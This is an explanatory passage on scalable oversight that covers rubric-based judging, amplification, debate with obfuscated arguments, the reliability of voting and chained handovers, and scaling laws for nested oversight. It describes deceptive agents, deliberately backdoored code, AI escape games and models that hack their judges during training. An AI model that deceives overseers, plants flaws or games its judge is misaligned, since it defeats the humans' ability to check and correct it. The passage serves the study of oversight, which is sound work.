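The trained author often worked out intermediate results and included them in the criteria, so the small judge only had to check for matches. The judge then depends on those results being right.

The researchers used no human labels to decide which answer was better. In one method, they assumed that answers from later in training were better than earlier ones. If training starts to make answers worse, this method rewards rubrics that score the worse answers higher. The rubric author also had no extra time or tools, so the experiment tests the repeated handover between author and model more than amplification.

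The gains may not continue for long. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same kind of fixed schedule, and its average score on five tests rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000. By the end, all the sampled answers to 44% of questions had identical scores, so the model could learn nothing from those questions. They got better results on all eight of their tasks by switching to rubric training only when scores stopped separating the answers.

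### Splitting the check and splitting the search

A rubric lets a judge check an answer in parts, which can help a weak judge considerably. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a language model extracts individual facts from a record of an AI agent's behaviour, and a logic program combines them into a verdict. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents far more accurately than the best ordinary judge did. But the verdict is correct only if the system looks for the right facts.

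Amplification also has to help identify criteria while the rubric is being written, before the judge starts work. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system, with subquestions about which design is more useful, which costs more, and what risks each one has. A rubric could include the first two as they stand. The third requires a search, and its results determine what to examine next. A person using amplification can choose each subquestion after seeing the previous answers, whereas a finished rubric contains only the criteria its author has already found.

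Several methods from 2026 automate parts of that search:

- *Rubricon* (2026) lists the requirements in a user's request, finds those the rubric misses and turns them into criteria. It skips anything that does not trace back to the request, so it could overlook a warning about ibuprofen that the patient did not know to ask for.
- *EvoRubric* (2026) has the model read eight of its own answers alongside the existing criteria and suggest what the criteria leave out.
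- *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) takes criteria that too many sample answers meet and divides them into finer ones.

More attempts help when the author sometimes produces the right criterion. If one copy has a 10% chance of suggesting the ibuprofen warning, at least one of 20 independent copies will suggest it with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. The author only has to recognise a good suggestion, which is usually easier than producing one. Extra copies don't help if none of them has learned about the interaction or can look it up.

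### Tasks that do not split

A reader has to see the whole answer to judge some of its qualities. Someone who sees only one paragraph of a story cannot tell whether the ending is moving, and combining the opinions of 50 such readers may not help much.

Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a task can be inefficient as long as it helps at all. The trained model doesn't have to copy the split, and may learn to treat the problem as a whole. They also point out that organisations often outperform individuals. These points address the objection that splitting is slow, but not the objection that for some tasks no split improves on one careful reader.

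In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI models helps establish whether the next is safe to release. Even after that assessment is split into parts, some are hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard it as an open question how often that is true in safety research.

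*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* makes the broader criticism that the answers to separate objections may not fit together, since no single concrete version of the scheme seems to overcome all the difficulties at once. For example, small subquestions are easy to check but can lose the context, while large ones keep the context but require more trust in the copy that answers them. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think his proposals obscure the core difficulty of making AI safe, while Christiano is not convinced there is a deep core difficulty.

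### Long arguments with hidden flaws

A long argument can contain a mistake that no check reveals. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, which both debating models can recognize as flawed even though finding the flaw would take too much computation. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Checking every step soon becomes impractical, since an argument that splits into ten parts at each of six levels has a million parts at the bottom. The criterion "every step is valid" is the right requirement, but it does not reduce the number of steps the judge has to check.

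The weakness can also be spread over all the steps of the argument. If each of 1,000 independent steps is 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. At 99.99% per step, it is 90%. A judge would have to distinguish 99.9% from 99.99% confidence in the steps to know whether to believe the conclusion.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial answer. In this form of debate, one model splits a claim into smaller ones and another estimates how likely each is to be true. The honest side can win without expanding the whole argument, but only if the models can answer every subquestion that arises and the conclusion does not depend too precisely on the estimated probabilities. The 1,000-step argument fails the second condition. A rubric author could require answers to avoid such fragile arguments, but this would also reject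 some true conclusions that have no shorter support. The restriction is unnecessary where a computer can check every step, as in a formal proof.

### Voting and chains

Combining several weak authors can produce a better answer key. Suppose five authors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. A majority is right if at least three of them are:

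$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.7^{i}\,0.3^{5-i} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

| Number of authors | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |

If five authors always make the same errors, their majority vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as one author. If they all give the same answer on half the questions and err independently on the rest, the vote is right 77% of the time. Copies of one model are likely to share many errors, so voting among them is likely to help little. Copies can still be useful in amplification, which can give them different subquestions.

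Voting makes the result worse when most authors are wrong, as the last column shows. It also drops criteria that most authors forget, so collecting all the suggestions and checking each one is better than keeping only the popular ones.

*EnsemW2S* (2025) found that combining weak models to generate labels together, word by word, improved the strong model trained on those labels. The weak models wrote labels, not rubrics, but the result suggests that weak supervisors can differ in useful ways.

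The risk of failure grows with each handover from one author to the next. If each round of rubric writing and training produces a reliable next author with probability 0.9, and one failure makes every later author unreliable, all five rounds succeed with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59%. A 90% chance of success over five rounds requires each round to be about 98% reliable.

Shared causes of failure affect a chain differently from a vote. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when errors in a chain tend to occur together, the chain is at least as likely to finish without an error as it would be if they were independent. In the extreme case, where all five rounds succeed or fail together, the chain is as reliable as a single round, at 90%.

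The 59% figure also holds only if no later round repairs an earlier failure. If each round has a 50% chance of repairing one, the probability that the chain has no unrepaired failure is 84% after five rounds and settles at about 83% after many. But the next author must notice a mistake to repair it, and an author with the same blind spot will not.

Bowkis and colleagues warn that developers may correct errors in safety work too late, because they might discover a mistaken assessment only after releasing a dangerous model. They also warn that shared errors can make the evidence for a handover look too strong. The current model might write ten papers with evidence that its successor is safe, but if all ten rest on the same false assumption, they provide much less support than ten independent results.

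### Measuring nested oversight

Nested oversight is a chain in which each trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such chains would succeed. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and rated both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score in the game is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

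$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer whose score is 400 points lower therefore wins one game in 11.

The researchers also gave each model a general ability score, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. In their framework, a model's skill at a game is constant up to some level of general ability, rises in a straight line above it, and then levels off. The overseer and the opponent have separate lines, because extra ability may help one role more than the other.

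The researchers fitted these lines to results from four games and used them to calculate the success of nested oversight when the final opponent's general score is 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after hearing two debaters | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden traitor in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
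| Backdoor Code | Detect a deliberate flaw in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks much better than the others partly because a judge who chose a side at random would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

The 400-point gap is also larger than any the researchers tested. Their models' general scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so the estimates depend on the fitted lines continuing beyond the data. The researchers ran only single steps of oversight and estimated a chain's success by multiplying the predicted probabilities, which assumes that a failure at one step does not affect the others.

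The calculation also shows when it helps to add intermediate models. Suppose general ability improves both roles at the same rate. Let $D$ be the total gap in general ability, $a$ the overseer's advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and $n$ the number of equal steps. The chance that every step succeeds is

$$P(n) = \left(1+10^{(D/n-a)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

For a gap of 800 points, this gives:

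| Steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Smaller steps make each game easier but add chances to fail. Four steps are much better than one when the advantage is large, but every added step makes success less likely when there is no advantage.

### What carries over to rubrics

None of the four games tested oversight with rubrics, so the percentages do not estimate how often a chain of rubric authors would work. The reasoning about steps could still apply. An author who is only as capable as the evaluated model has an advantage when good criteria are easier to write than good answers, as in the task of finding two whole numbers whose product is 8,633. A chain of small steps is more promising for such tasks than for those where the author must first solve the problem.

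The games differ from rubric grading in other ways. The overseer sees its opponent's moves before deciding, whereas a rubric author usually writes the criteria before the evaluated model answers. A separate judge then applies those criteria and adds its own errors. The games also end in a win or a loss, but a rubric can be right on most questions and training on it can still give a model one bad habit. The researchers instructed the opponents to deceive, while many rubric failures come from honest mistakes. To estimate the lines for rubrics, researchers would need authors of different abilities to write criteria for models of different abilities. They would then measure how well each rubric separated right answers from wrong ones, using the same judge throughout.

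A later experiment suggests that the capability gap between two models is not enough to predict how oversight will fail. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes training models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems, using judges that had no answer key. The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but the models' accuracy on new problems did not clearly improve in any of the 12 combinations. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the other judges accepted 76–99%.

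In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over the model in training was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a more capable judge with a smaller lead. Across all 12 combinations, better judges tended to be fooled less. The sample was too small to separate the effect of a judge's ability from the effect of its lead. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they graded, so the experiment provides little evidence about the weaker overseers that nested oversight depends on.
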